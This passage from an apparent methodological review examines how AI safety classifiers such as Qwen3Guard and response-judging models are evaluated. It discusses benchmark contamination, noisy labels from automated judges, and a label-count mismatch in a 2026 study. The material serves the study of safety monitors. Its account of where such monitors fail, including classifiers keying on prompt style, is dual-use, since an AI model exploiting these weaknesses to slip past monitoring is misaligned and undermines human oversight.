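- For contamination, someone could write new prompts in the style of the public ones and label them by the same rule. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90%, memorised test items could not explain its fall. If it caught far fewer, contamination would be a likely cause.
- For labels, independent annotators could apply the classifier's own policy to both sets without knowing which prompts were new.
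- For hardness, developers could train a copy of the classifier on some of the new prompts and test it on similar ones by another author. Both sets would need many harmless prompts in the same professional style, or the copy could succeed by flagging the style itself.

### Held-out benchmarks for safety judges

Other classifiers judge the chatbot's response instead of the request. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained small classifiers for this task and kept two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, out of training and model selection. They also put all responses to the same question in either the training data or the validation data, so that a classifier could not rely on recognising questions from training.

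The test contained 42,899 responses from four chatbots to 1,400 benchmark items. The smaller of the two main classifiers had a recall of 57.8% and a precision of 51.9%, while the larger had a recall of 85.4% and a precision of 30.4%. Their AUCs were 0.939 and 0.929 respectively, so the larger one's higher recall came mainly from flagging more responses, not from better ranking.

Holding out the benchmarks prevents direct contamination but does not ensure that the labels fit the responses. Jeon and colleagues state that they took each label from the benchmark's prompt and did not label the responses. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, its response is safe, but this method labels it harmful. A classifier that correctly passes the refusal would then be counted as missing harmful content.

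The published results do not quite fit that description. They imply that only about 5% of the 1,400 responses were labelled harmful, but JailbreakBench's 100 harmful items alone make up 7%. The scores may therefore be based on different labels from the ones described, which makes the recall and precision hard to interpret.

The training labels came from a majority vote of seven automated judges, whose agreement was only 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa. When Jeon and colleagues restricted the test to responses the judges largely agreed on, the smaller classifier's F1 rose from 0.547 to 0.800. They take this as evidence that inconsistent labels were the main limit on performance. But responses the judges agree on are also likely to be easier to classify, so the same rise could occur even if every label were correct. Having people label a random sample of the responses, including disputed ones, would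 help separate the two explanations.
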